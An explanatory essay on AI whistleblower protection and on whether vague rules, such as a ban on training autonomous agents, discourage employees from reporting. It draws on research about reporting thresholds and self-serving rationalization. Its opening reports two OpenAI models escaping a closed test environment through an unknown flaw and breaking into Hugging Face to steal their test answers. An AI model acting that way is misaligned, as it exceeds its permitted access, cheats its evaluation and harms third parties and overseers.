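In July, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a closed test environment. They used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reported that the models had worked on their own for days.

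Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had avoided the safeguards in February by denying that its model had long-range autonomy. He argued that the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly had it, and asked where the safeguards were now. His point is strong for the July models, because a High model that operates alone for days would need the safeguards on either reading of the table. But the July attack involved newer models, so it cannot show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex five months earlier.

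Johnston and others went further and said the July models appeared to be Critical, a level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and execute a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the July attack, but he admitted that OpenAI could dispute this because the flaws the models exploited might not have been severe enough. The problem this time was mostly vague wording, since people who agreed about what the models had done could still disagree about whether a target was hardened or an attack novel.

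OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models met the Critical standard. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a different model, Astra, was the first it had designated Critical, which means it had not given that label to the models that attacked Hugging Face.

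### A staff survey at Anthropic

Anthropic staff disagreed about a threshold before any outsider was involved. Under the company's safety policy at the time, a model would reach the AI research threshold when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published the same week as OpenAI's for GPT-5.3-Codex, describes a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace a junior researcher in their field, either already or after three months of work on the software around it.

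Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely even after three months of improvements. Three thought it likely with the improvements, and two thought the model could do it already. Some of these five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this, such as saying that the model could not manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It counted none of the 16 as believing that the model could meet the threshold within three months.

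These people used the model in their daily work and knew the job it was supposed to replace. More access would have added little, yet nearly a third of them initially gave answers implying that the company was at or near a serious threshold. Some of the disagreement disappeared when someone explained what the threshold meant, so a short conversation can resolve some doubts about classification.

Anthropic also followed up only with the employees whose answers would have created difficulties for the company, so any misunderstanding among the other eleven would have gone unnoticed. People may also find it awkward to keep disagreeing with their employer on a question as loose as what counts as replacing a researcher. The inconsistent answers gave Anthropic a legitimate reason to check, and the company published the original split, which lets outsiders judge. It also said it expected such assessments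 to become much more ambiguous. An employee considering a report would have had to decide whether to act on her first answer or her revised one.

### What a reporter has to believe

Most whistleblower laws use some form of "reasonable belief" test, which protects an employee who had sensible grounds for a concern even if it proves wrong. American tribunals usually divide the test into two parts. The employee must sincerely believe what she reports, and a reasonable person with her training, in her position, must be able to believe it too. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), for example, two employees lost their jobs after complaining about false data in clinical trials. The US Labor Department's review board decided that they did not have to prove an actual fraud to qualify for protection under federal securities law.

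The test works well for factual doubt. If the engineer on the coding assistant sees logs that appear to show a banned training run, and the logs turn out to be mislabelled, she had good grounds and should keep her protection. The test can also protect an employee who misclassifies what she saw, as long as a sensible colleague could have read the rule the same way. An employee who had reported OpenAI in February would have had a good argument that her reading was sensible, since the company itself said its wording could give the impression she had formed.

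But a judge applies the test only after the employee has spoken, so she has to predict the result. Her expertise may also count against her, because a tribunal could expect a specialist in AI safety to know how people in her field understand a term. Her employer has some protection too. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance with a framework, but it exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a rule has two reasonable readings, the law may therefore protect both an employee who alleges a breach and a company that denies it.

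SB 53 also has its own whistleblower protection. An employee may report information if she has reasonable cause to believe that her employer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold as for the duty to publish a framework, must provide an anonymous internal channel and update the reporter every month on what they are doing about her concern.

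However, the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team would qualify. An engineer who maintains a training routine for a coding assistant probably would not, and neither would a contractor. California's general whistleblower law does protect ordinary employees, but for this purpose it requires reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken a law or regulation. So the people who build the training systems, and who may know most about them, have to rely on a claim of violation, while their colleagues in safety can also rely on a claim of danger.

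The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan bill in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, in any role, at companies that develop or deploy AI. It would protect them when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that could let somebody steal the technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make them sign away these rights.

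European Union law depends more on breaches. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors, job applicants and others who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, which have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that it fell within the scope of the directive. The second condition requires her to judge whether the directive covers what she reports, but she doesn't have to be certain. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have not yet happened, and it treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach even if the conduct is not strictly unlawful. An engineer who saw her company splitting one long episode into many short ones to stay under a limit could therefore have a case, if the limit were part of EU law. Each member state applies the directive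 through its own legislation, so her exact protection would depend on where she worked.

### Reporting a danger instead of a violation

Danger-based protection exists because people can see that something is unsafe before legislators prohibit it. For example, the July attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cited Politico. If a member of OpenAI's safety staff had warned the Attorney General about the models involved beforehand, she might have struggled to name a section of the act that the company was violating. She could still have argued that she had reasonable cause to believe the models were dangerous, without having to decide whether they were High or Critical, or what "in conjunction with" meant.

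She would have faced a different classification question, though. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and the danger has to be specific and substantial. An employee may be no better able to judge whether a model could cause harm on that scale than whether it counts as an agent. The July models stole test answers, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the same behaviour might have led to a catastrophe.

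Protecting employees who report concerns also does little to make an authority act. A regulator who receives a credible warning but finds no breach may have nothing to enforce. According to Mission Local, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the July attack even though there was no obvious SB 53 violation. But the attack was already public by then, whereas an employee warning about a model that had not yet done anything wrong would be asking officials to intervene based on a prediction.

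Employees especially need to understand a tools-only rule, because it is meant to stop developers from building agents before the agents become dangerous, and many breaches would look harmless at the time. A company could clearly violate the rule by training its coding assistant on long office tasks, yet produce a model that causes only minor errors, such as misfiled invoices. An engineer who noticed could not honestly say that the model threatened dozens of lives. She would have to report a violation instead, and for that she would need to know what the rule meant.

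## Whether unclear rules reduce reporting

If enough employees stay silent because they cannot tell whether a rule forbids their work, an authority that relies on them will miss violations it would have heard about under a clearer rule. This argument has three premises:

1. Employees report when they are confident enough that someone has broken a rule.
2. A general prohibition, which describes forbidden work by its purpose or character ("do not train autonomous agents"), lowers that confidence in borderline cases.
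3. Other ways of raising a concern do not make up for the lost reports.

If all three are true, a general prohibition should lead to fewer reports than a bright line, meaning a rule whose breach anyone can confirm by checking a fact, usually a number. Nobody appears to have tested the whole argument on AI staff. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, child protection and accounting, and much of it records what people said they would do.

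### How much confidence people need

A simple model shows why confidence should matter. Let *p* be the employee's estimate of the chance that an authority will agree with her and act. Let *B* be what a successful report is worth to her, including the knowledge that she did the right thing, and *C* what reporting will cost her whether or not it succeeds. She reports if

$$pB > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{B}$$

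If success matters twice as much to an employee as the harm she would suffer by reporting, she needs to think the chance of success, *p*, is better than 50 per cent. A clearer rule should raise *p* in cases that clearly break it. People don't calculate like this, but the model separates doubt about the rule from fear of the consequences.

Researchers came close to testing the first premise in English hospitals in 1998. They gave 315 doctors, nurses and midwives nine short stories in which a colleague followed a protocol (a written procedure for the task), deliberately departed from it, or improvised because none existed. In one story, a nurse checked a patient's blood alone before a transfusion although the protocol called for two people. Each story had three versions, with a good, poor or bad outcome for the patient, and respondents rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to tell a superior.

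Staff were most likely to report a broken protocol, less likely to report improvisation and least likely to report a colleague who had followed the rules. A worse outcome also made reporting more likely, but none of the three professions was likely to report improvisation, even if the patient had suffered. The researchers suggested that professionals want strong grounds before they challenge a colleague, and that a protocol provides them. In their earlier focus groups, nurses had used protocols to back up their arguments with doctors. A clear rule could give similar support to an engineer arguing with her manager about whether a project is an agent.

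The doctors gave protocols less weight. Even when a violation had a bad outcome, their average rating was only 2.97, about the middle of the scale. The researchers suggested that this was because many doctors see protocols as a threat to their independence and because reporting a colleague is taboo in medicine. Senior AI researchers, who are also used to relying on their own judgment, might respond more like the doctors than the nurses.

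The study supports the first premise only in part. It compared a rule with no rule, whereas an AI employee would be comparing a clear rule with a vague one. Deliberately ignoring a protocol looks more blameworthy than improvising, so respondents may have been reacting to blame rather than to the rule. The violation and improvisation stories also seem to have differed in more than the protocol. The respondents were volunteers imagining a conversation with a superior, which is a much smaller step than contacting a regulator.

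Surveys of Americans legally required to report child abuse give similar results. In *Report Decision-Making Patterns Among Mandated Child Abuse Reporters*, Zellman described cases to respondents across the country and asked for five judgments about each: how serious it was, whether it counted as abuse or neglect, whether the law required a report, whether a report would help the child, and whether it would help the rest of the family. The judgment about the law was most closely related to the intention to report. However, the five judgments were strongly related to each other, so part of this relationship may come from respondents deciding to report first and then concluding that the law required it. The effect looks smaller in *The effect of statutory regulations on Social Workers’ decisions to report child maltreatment*, a survey of 710 social workers in New York City. They understood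 the same state law differently, and their understanding had a significant but small effect on whether they would report.

An accounting experiment varied the strength of the evidence instead of the rule. Participants considered a fraud with strong or weak evidence at a company that did or did not reward internal reporting. In every condition, they were more willing to report inside the company than to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They were most willing to go to the Commission when the evidence was strong and the company offered a reward. When the evidence was weak, the reward made them less willing to go to the Commission.

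This experiment is about factual doubt, not classification doubt. It is relevant to AI companies because doubt may affect where people take a concern as well as whether they raise it. A company that paid staff for internal reports might keep doubtful cases from reaching the regulator, perhaps unintentionally.

### How differently professionals read the same words

Paediatricians provide the best evidence that experts read a vague legal phrase differently. Most American states require certain professionals to report child abuse once they have a "reasonable suspicion" or something similar. *Reasonable suspicion* (Levi and Brown, 2005) reports a survey of the 2,051 Pennsylvania members of the American Academy of Pediatrics, of whom 1,249 replied. Respondents imagined that they had examined an injured child and gathered all the information they could. They were asked how high abuse would have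 to rank on their list of possible explanations, and how probable it would have to be, to justify reasonable suspicion.

| Rank that abuse would need | Share of paediatricians | Probability that abuse would need | Share of paediatricians |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or second | 12% | 75% or more | 15% |
| Third or fourth | 41% | 60 to 70% | 25% |
| Fifth to tenth | 47% | 40 to 50% | 25% |
| | | 10 to 35% | 35% |

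Two doctors who agreed that abuse was 40 per cent likely could therefore disagree about whether the law required a report. Doctors also commonly said that abuse had to be 50 to 60 per cent likely, but that it could rank fourth or fifth among the possible explanations. These answers conflict, because an explanation that is more than 50 per cent likely must rank first. Levi and Brown found this kind of inconsistency in 85 per cent of respondents.

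Experience did not help much. Trainees answered like experienced doctors, and self-described experts and people who frequently reported abuse did not answer very differently from the rest. Levi and Whitehead (2008), in *Child Abuse Experts Show Wide Variability in Setting the Threshold for Reporting*, surveyed specialists at the annual meeting of an honour society for child abuse experts and found wide variation among them too. Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, put the same questions to 1,581 German paediatricians and compared their answers with the American ones. German law does not oblige doctors to report, and its threshold translates literally as "weighty evidence". The answers varied more within each country than between the two, although only about 9 per cent of the German doctors contacted took part.

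An AI employee might have to interpret both "reasonable suspicion", which describes how sure the reporter must be, and "autonomous agent", which describes what a company must not build. Doctors who report child abuse can also draw on decades of case law, training and experience, none of which would exist for a new tools-only rule. The disagreement among 16 Anthropic employees about whether a model could replace a junior researcher suggests that AI staff would have similar trouble.

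However, people who disagree about what a rule means may still report. More than a third of the paediatricians would have suspected abuse at a probability of 35 per cent or less, and those doctors might report often. If ten engineers all know that their company trains a coding assistant in three-hour episodes with nobody watching, perhaps four of them would say this violates a rule against "long" unattended episodes. All ten would call it a violation under a limit of one hour, and none would under a limit of eight hours. The clear rule makes the engineers agree, but whether it produces more reports than the vague one depends on the limit that legislators choose.

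The second premise therefore needs qualifying, because a general prohibition makes staff less confident if they read it narrowly and more confident if they read it broadly. It would reduce reporting overall if most staff read it narrowly, which is plausible when the employer supplies the interpretation.

Benjamin Levi told Relias Media, in *'Reasonable suspicion' in suspected child abuse cases*, that people who report suspected child abuse would agree better, though not perfectly, if they had a rough probability to work from. His own survey is a reason for caution about that prediction, because doctors who gave a number often contradicted it a moment later. A limit on the length of a training episode would be easier to apply, since an engineer can look up the length but a doctor has to estimate the probability of abuse.

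### What 30 whistleblower cases can show

One test of the argument is how well actual whistleblowers understood what they had seen. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews and news reports to record 58 details, including what the whistleblower knew and what might have discouraged them.

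At least 90 per cent had what Beri and Baker call complete knowledge of the wrongdoing, meaning they knew its general scope and nature. For example, they might know that a company was committing mass fraud but not know the exact sum. The three main deterrents were retaliation (43 to 83 per cent of cases), social costs such as losing the respect of colleagues (47 to 77 per cent), and doubt that anyone would act on the report (40 to 83 per cent). The ranges are wide because the sources were often incomplete. For retaliation, the lower figure counts the 13 cases where the evidence showed it was a deterrent, and the higher one adds 12 cases where the evidence was unclear.

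Nearly everyone in the sample understood the wrongdoing, but the sample includes only people who reported, so the finding doesn't show that confusion rarely keeps people quiet. Suppose that 100 employees see work that breaks a tools-only rule and ten report it. Perhaps 90 recognized the violation and 80 of them were too frightened to speak, or perhaps only 12 recognized it and nearly all of them spoke. In either case, a researcher who interviewed the ten reporters would find that they knew what they had seen, but could not tell from the interviews how many of the other 90 had failed to recognize a violation.

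Beri and Baker acknowledge that they selected only successful reports, and they tried to compensate by collecting information about colleagues who stayed silent. That helps with colleagues who knew and chose not to speak, but news reports rarely mention those who never realised anything was wrong. The researchers also recorded five kinds of deterrent, including legal consequences and harm to the organisation. None of the five covers doubt about whether the conduct broke a rule, so the results could not have shown that such doubt was common.

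In their recommendations, they point out that violations of AI rules may not be clear-cut, and that an employee may struggle to judge whether a system is high-risk before anyone has used it. They suggest that a government whistleblower office include a body that would tell potential reporters whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred.

A survey of current staff could reach people who never reported anything. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI employees with concerns, is running one at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers concerns staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the available channels. Coventry University's ethics board approved the questions. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published one as of December 2026.

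Even the full survey results may not show whether unclear rules reduce reporting, because employees who have thought about whistleblowing are more likely to answer, and respondents can't mention violations they didn't recognize. A better test would give AI engineers the same descriptions of training runs, randomly assign each engineer either a general prohibition or a numerical limit, and ask whether they would report each run. Some runs should break both rules and others only one, because the effect of a clear rule depends on where its limit falls.

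### Where unsure employees can go

Someone who is unsure whether a rule covers her project can ask internally instead of filing an official report or staying silent. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first raised their concern internally, though at least 83 per cent eventually reported externally. An internal question works best when the person answering has no stake in the answer. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal launched on National Whistleblower Day, criticized five of the six AI companies it examined for not publishing their whistleblowing policies.

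Employees can also ask outsiders. AIWI's *Third Opinion* service is for people at leading AI companies who have noticed something worrying and want to know whether experts would share their concern. The employee submits a question over Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and helps AIWI choose independent experts, who then answer her anonymously. She does not have to reveal confidential information.

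This could help an engineer who wonders whether other specialists would call three-hour episodes unusual. It would help less if the answer depended on confidential details she had to leave out. The experts also have no authority to decide what a law means, and they might disagree, as the paediatricians did.

Many AI employees raise concerns without claiming that anyone has broken a rule. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned about the technology, colleagues wrote that he had only made their group chat public, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Staff at several companies discussed the risks in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged top executives to pause development until the technology was safer.

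But most of these concerns were about the speed of AI development in general. A regulator enforcing a tools-only rule needs to know which team is training which model in a forbidden way, and a resignation letter about the industry gives the regulator little to check. These routes probably recover some of the lost warnings, but few of the specific reports enforcement would need.

### Fear and futility

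The strongest objection to the argument is that AI staff may know what is wrong and still be afraid to say so. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A clearer definition of a violation would not have made his decision much easier.

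In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers denied that their dealings with outside parties had gone beyond their jobs. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating the attack on Hugging Face. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), presents the firings as evidence that companies cannot regulate themselves. Koch founded AIWI and campaigns for whistleblowers, and the facts are in dispute. Whoever is right, other employees may now be less sure what they can safely tell an evaluator. Confidentiality rules can be as unclear as rules about agents, and an engineer who is certain that her company has broken the law may still not know which documents she can show to prove it.

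A much larger figure comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted and 40 per cent fear of losing shares. This is weak evidence about reporting violations, because the 82 per cent figure combines safety with ordinary worries about accuracy and covers only silence that respondents blamed on professional risk. It leaves out anyone who kept quiet because she was not sure a rule applied.

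People in fields with long-established reporting systems also stay quiet when they doubt that anyone will act. PsychiatryOnline summarised interviews with American clinicians about deciding whether to report suspected child abuse. Those who had not reported often said they worried that child protection services would not investigate. Clearer legal wording would not remove that worry if the agency lacked staff.

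In the model, these obstacles combine because fear raises *C*, the cost of reporting, and so raises the confidence an employee needs before reporting. Take an engineer who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the authority will agree with her and act. If *C* is a fifth of what success is worth to her, she needs only 20 per cent confidence and will report. If *C* is nine-tenths, she needs 90 per cent and will stay silent, though a clearer rule might persuade her to report. If *C* is greater than the value of success, she will stay silent however clear the rule is.

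Clearer wording should therefore matter most to employees who face real but bearable risks. It would do little for someone who stands to lose millions of dollars or her right to live in the country, unless the authority also protected or paid her.

### Whether a broad rule brings in more reports

A broad rule may be less clear than a precise one, but it covers more conduct. Sayidali and colleagues point to the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter in June 2024 calling for a right to warn the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A precise numerical limit could leave AI staff in the same position if a dangerous project stayed under it. Under a general ban on agents, they could at least argue that the project was forbidden.

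The closest thing to a direct test of legal wording suggests that looser language brings in more reports. Some American states require a report when a professional "suspects" abuse, and others when she "believes" it has happened. *Statutory threshold wording is associated with child maltreatment reporting* (2023) compared these states using official figures for 2010 to 2017. In the "suspect" states, the odds of a report were about 13 per cent higher, and so were the odds that officials accepted the report for a response. But the odds that they confirmed the abuse were about 8 per cent lower.

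States differ in many ways besides their wording, and Suuberg, in *"Believe" States and "Suspect" States*, notes that the researchers called for further work on other explanations. The comparison is also about how sure a reporter must be, whereas a tools-only rule would differ in what it forbids. Still, it suggests that a lower bar may bring in more reports but a smaller share of correct ones. Child protection agencies expect to investigate many reports they cannot confirm. But under the draft superintelligence treaty, a run of mistaken reports could make governments less willing to approve later inspections.

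The hospital study supports both sides of this dispute. Staff were ready to report a broken protocol, which favours precise rules. But a company that trained an agent just under a numerical limit would be like the colleague who improvised, and its staff might keep quiet because no rule forbade the work.

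## How staff persuade themselves in good faith that no rule was broken

Staff may also keep quiet about a forbidden project because they sincerely believe the rule allows it. Good-faith rationalization is a sincere but self-serving judgment that one's own or one's employer's conduct is allowed. It is a particular problem for a tools-only rule because the managers who approve a project and the engineers who could report it may interpret the rule in the same convenient way.

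### Lying, looking away and being wrong

Suppose a manager at the invented company tells his team that its three-hour training episodes comply with the rule against "long" unattended ones. If he thinks they do not, he is lying. If he suspects a problem and avoids opening the training logs, he is wilfully blind. If he misreads 180 minutes in the log as 180 seconds, he has made an honest error and would probably correct it once somebody pointed it out. He is rationalizing if he has read the log correctly and sincerely believes that three hours is not long, but would think otherwise if a competitor were running the project.

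In gradual drift, many small decisions lead a team to see as normal something it would once have rejected, and newcomers learn the current practice as the standard. This can happen without anyone making a self-serving judgment. But drift makes rationalization easier, because a manager who wants a reason to approve the next step can point to what the team already does.

Rationalization is harder for a potential reporter to detect than lying. A lying manager might describe the project one way to staff and another way to the regulator, or ask people not to put things in writing. An engineer who notices this has grounds for suspicion and perhaps a document as evidence. A manager who believes his own explanation will give it to anyone who asks, so the engineer has fewer such signs to notice.

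The engineer also has her own reasons to accept the explanation. She may own shares in the company, and she may have built part of the system, so concluding that the project is illegal would mean admitting that she helped break the law. Once she accepts that the project complies, she sees nothing to report.

### Experiments on avoiding the facts

The best-known experiment on convenient ignorance is in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Each participant chose how to split money with an anonymous partner. Option A paid the participant $6 and the partner $1, while option B paid them $5 each. About 74 per cent chose B, the fair option.

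In another version, participants still knew that A would pay them $6 and B $5, but not what their partner would get. There was an even chance that the partner's payments were the same as before or swapped, in which case A would be better for both of them. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44 per cent did not click, and 86 per cent of those chose A. Of the people who clicked and found that A would hurt their partner, only 25 per cent chose it.

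Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind version. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45 per cent, avoided the information. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a larger meta-analysis of 6,531 participants, found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they were given it.

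The share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across the studies that Grossman and Hua combined. They also cite experiments that found no effect in Norway, with charitable donations or in settings based on trust. Some participants who don't click may not be paying attention. Others may have motives besides making excuses, as tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) argue in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*.

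How researchers present the choice also affects how many people remain ignorant. In one experiment that Grossman and Hua describe, ignorance was most common when it was the default, much less common when participants had to choose actively, and rarest when the default was to reveal the payments. Similarly, more AI engineers may remain ignorant of how long an episode lasts if they have to ask another team than if the number appears on a screen they use every day.

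These experiments are mainly about wilful blindness. Participants could have learned everything they needed to know with one click, whereas an engineer can read every log and still be unsure how to classify the training.

### Experiments on bending the rule

The philosopher Kai Spiekermann similarly distinguishes facts about an action from facts about the norm that applies to it. His *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013) describes two experiments in which people shifted their view of the norm while knowing all the facts.

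In the first experiment, by the economist James Konow, participants each stuffed ten letters into envelopes. The experimenter credited one member of each pair with 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and told them both that the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid member then divided the pair's total. An equal split was clearly fair, since both had done the same work, but the dividers kept 59 per cent on average.

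To test whether this was plain selfishness, Konow unexpectedly asked the dividers to split the earnings of two strangers whose pay rates matched those of the first pair. The dividers now had nothing to gain, yet on average they still gave more to the better-paid stranger. Konow left out people whose choices did not fit the theory, and 39 per cent of the rest showed this bias. A control group that had only divided money between strangers split it equally. The dividers seem to have persuaded themselves that a higher pay rate, though arbitrary, deserved a larger share, although some may just have identified with the stranger in their own position.

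In the other experiment, by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, one player proposed how to divide $10 and the other could accept or reject the proposal. If it was rejected, neither got anything. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8 and give away $2, or let a coin decide between the two. Most players in both roles agreed that $5 each was fair and $8 to $2 was not. They differed over the more ambiguous coin toss, from which proposers stood to gain. It seemed fair to 81 per cent of proposers, compared with 51 per cent of receivers. Proposers also guessed that 76 per cent of receivers would accept it as fair.

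People appear to stretch a claim further when the facts behind it are vague. Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, proposed that factors people know they should ignore influence them more when the proper factors are ambiguous. Four later experiments applied this idea to how people describe uncertain information that only they have. The rewards and penalties for misleading stayed the same, but participants distorted the information only as far as its uncertainty and vagueness allowed. The effect depended on how justifiable a claim seemed to them. Participants who cared only about money would have had no reason to limit the distortion.

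An engineer's manager might therefore be unwilling to say a three-hour episode lasted ten minutes, but comfortable saying it isn't long. A rule that uses the word "long" lets him reach the answer he wants without thinking of himself as dishonest.

People sometimes use vague language because it serves their interests. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) asked participants to tell someone else the chance of drawing a red ball from a box. Participants whose pay depended on accuracy used words such as "probable" instead of a percentage 14 per cent of the time. Paying participants to push the other person's estimate up or down raised that share by 25 percentage points. Similar incentives raised it by 29 points among academic researchers describing study results to government policymakers.

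Many of these people seem to have chosen their words deliberately. Those who said they used words strategically responded more strongly to the incentive, so the experiment shows something closer to spin than to good-faith rationalization. But recipients tended to believe the messages even when they knew about the sender's incentive. A manager could therefore cynically describe a project in vague terms and still leave an engineer sincerely believing that it is legal.

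Participants in these experiments were mostly students or online volunteers playing for small sums, and none was deciding whether an employer had broken a law. AI staff have much more at stake, which could strengthen the temptation or make them more careful.

### Gradual drift before the Challenger launch

The standard account of gradual drift in an organisation is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets had let hot gas escape.

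The designers had not expected the gas to damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it and concluded that the joint still had an adequate safety margin. When later flights came back with similar or worse damage, they studied that too and again judged the risk acceptable. Each judgment became part of the evidence for the next. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

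Vaughan argued that NASA managers had largely followed the agency's procedures, and that the whole group's idea of an acceptable risk had changed. Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. In her account, the pressure to launch influenced them mainly through the culture, by shaping what seemed reasonable to people who thought they were doing their jobs properly.

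The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather because they thought cold would stop the rings from sealing. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Some engineers still objected despite the drift, but they had to argue against a record of earlier flights that they and their colleagues had accepted.

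Vaughan knew that the story ended in disaster, and hindsight makes warnings look more obvious than they were at the time. Drift was also easier to recognise at NASA than it would be in an AI company. The shuttle engineers could look at a damaged ring, while a coding assistant that has crossed a legal line may work better than before.

### The step-by-step argument

The company with the coding assistant could drift in the same way through its six stages, from autocomplete to general office work. A sincere manager might defend the last stage like this:

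1. Training the assistant to complete lines of code is permitted.
2. If one stage is permitted, so is the next, because the two differ so little.
3. Therefore, training the assistant to do general office work is permitted.

Step 2 is wrong because small differences add up. Suppose the first version works unattended for two minutes, and each new version works twice as long as the last. Few people would see a legal difference between two minutes and four, or between four and eight. But after eight doublings, the assistant works unattended for more than eight hours.

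The argument's fault is easier to see in reverse. If an assistant that does general office work unsupervised is forbidden, then the stage before it, which differs only a little, must be forbidden too, and so on back to autocomplete. The same reasoning proves both that everything is permitted and that everything is forbidden, so it cannot be sound in either direction.

Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Some think the reasoning fails because there is an exact boundary that nobody can know, while others think it fails because being a heap is a matter of degree. An engineer can reject the manager's argument without settling this. The manager has to compare the last stage with the rule, not just with the stage before, and that comparison may show that the stage is legal.

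Staff can also be mistaken when they say an earlier stage was "permitted." If a regulator approved that stage, treating a very similar project the same way is ordinary legal reasoning. But perhaps more often, "permitted" only means that nobody objected. A product manager who approved an assistant that could run its tests ten times did not decide anything about an assistant that works for three hours.

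The engineer may not notice either mistake from inside the project. In her daily work she tends to compare this month's training run with last month's, and the difference may be a higher limit in a settings file. If she joined at stage 4, she never saw the earlier versions. If she has been there from the start and objects at stage 5, she may have to explain why she said nothing at stage 4. Her colleagues probably see the project as she does, and Spiekermann points out that a biased belief is much easier to hold when all of one's peers share it.

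### The 2001 dispute over biodefence projects

Governments have had similar arguments about weapons research. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, prohibits countries from developing or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Whether a country has broken these bans therefore depends on why it did the work or what it designed a device to do.

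On 4 September 2001, the *New York Times* reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed several secret American biodefence projects. In one, the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb. Officials said it lacked some parts of a working weapon and that the tests used only harmless substitutes.

The Bush administration said that all the projects complied with the treaty because their purpose was to understand a threat. Some officials in the previous administration had disagreed about the model of the Soviet bomb, because they thought the treaty prohibited building even part of a germ bomb for any reason. Both sides had an argument from the treaty's text. The Soviet designers had plainly intended the bomb for hostile use, but the Americans who copied it had not.

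Both groups of officials knew much more than the public but still disagreed, so this was mainly a case of classification doubt. The doubt was hard to settle because the rule depended on purpose. Ridout (2023) observes in *Choosing for the Right Reasons* that deciding whether someone is following the law often means investigating their reasons as well as their actions. The people running a secret project know the most about its purpose, and they are likely to think well of their own reasons. Secrecy also kept out readers from other governments, who might have judged those reasons less generously.

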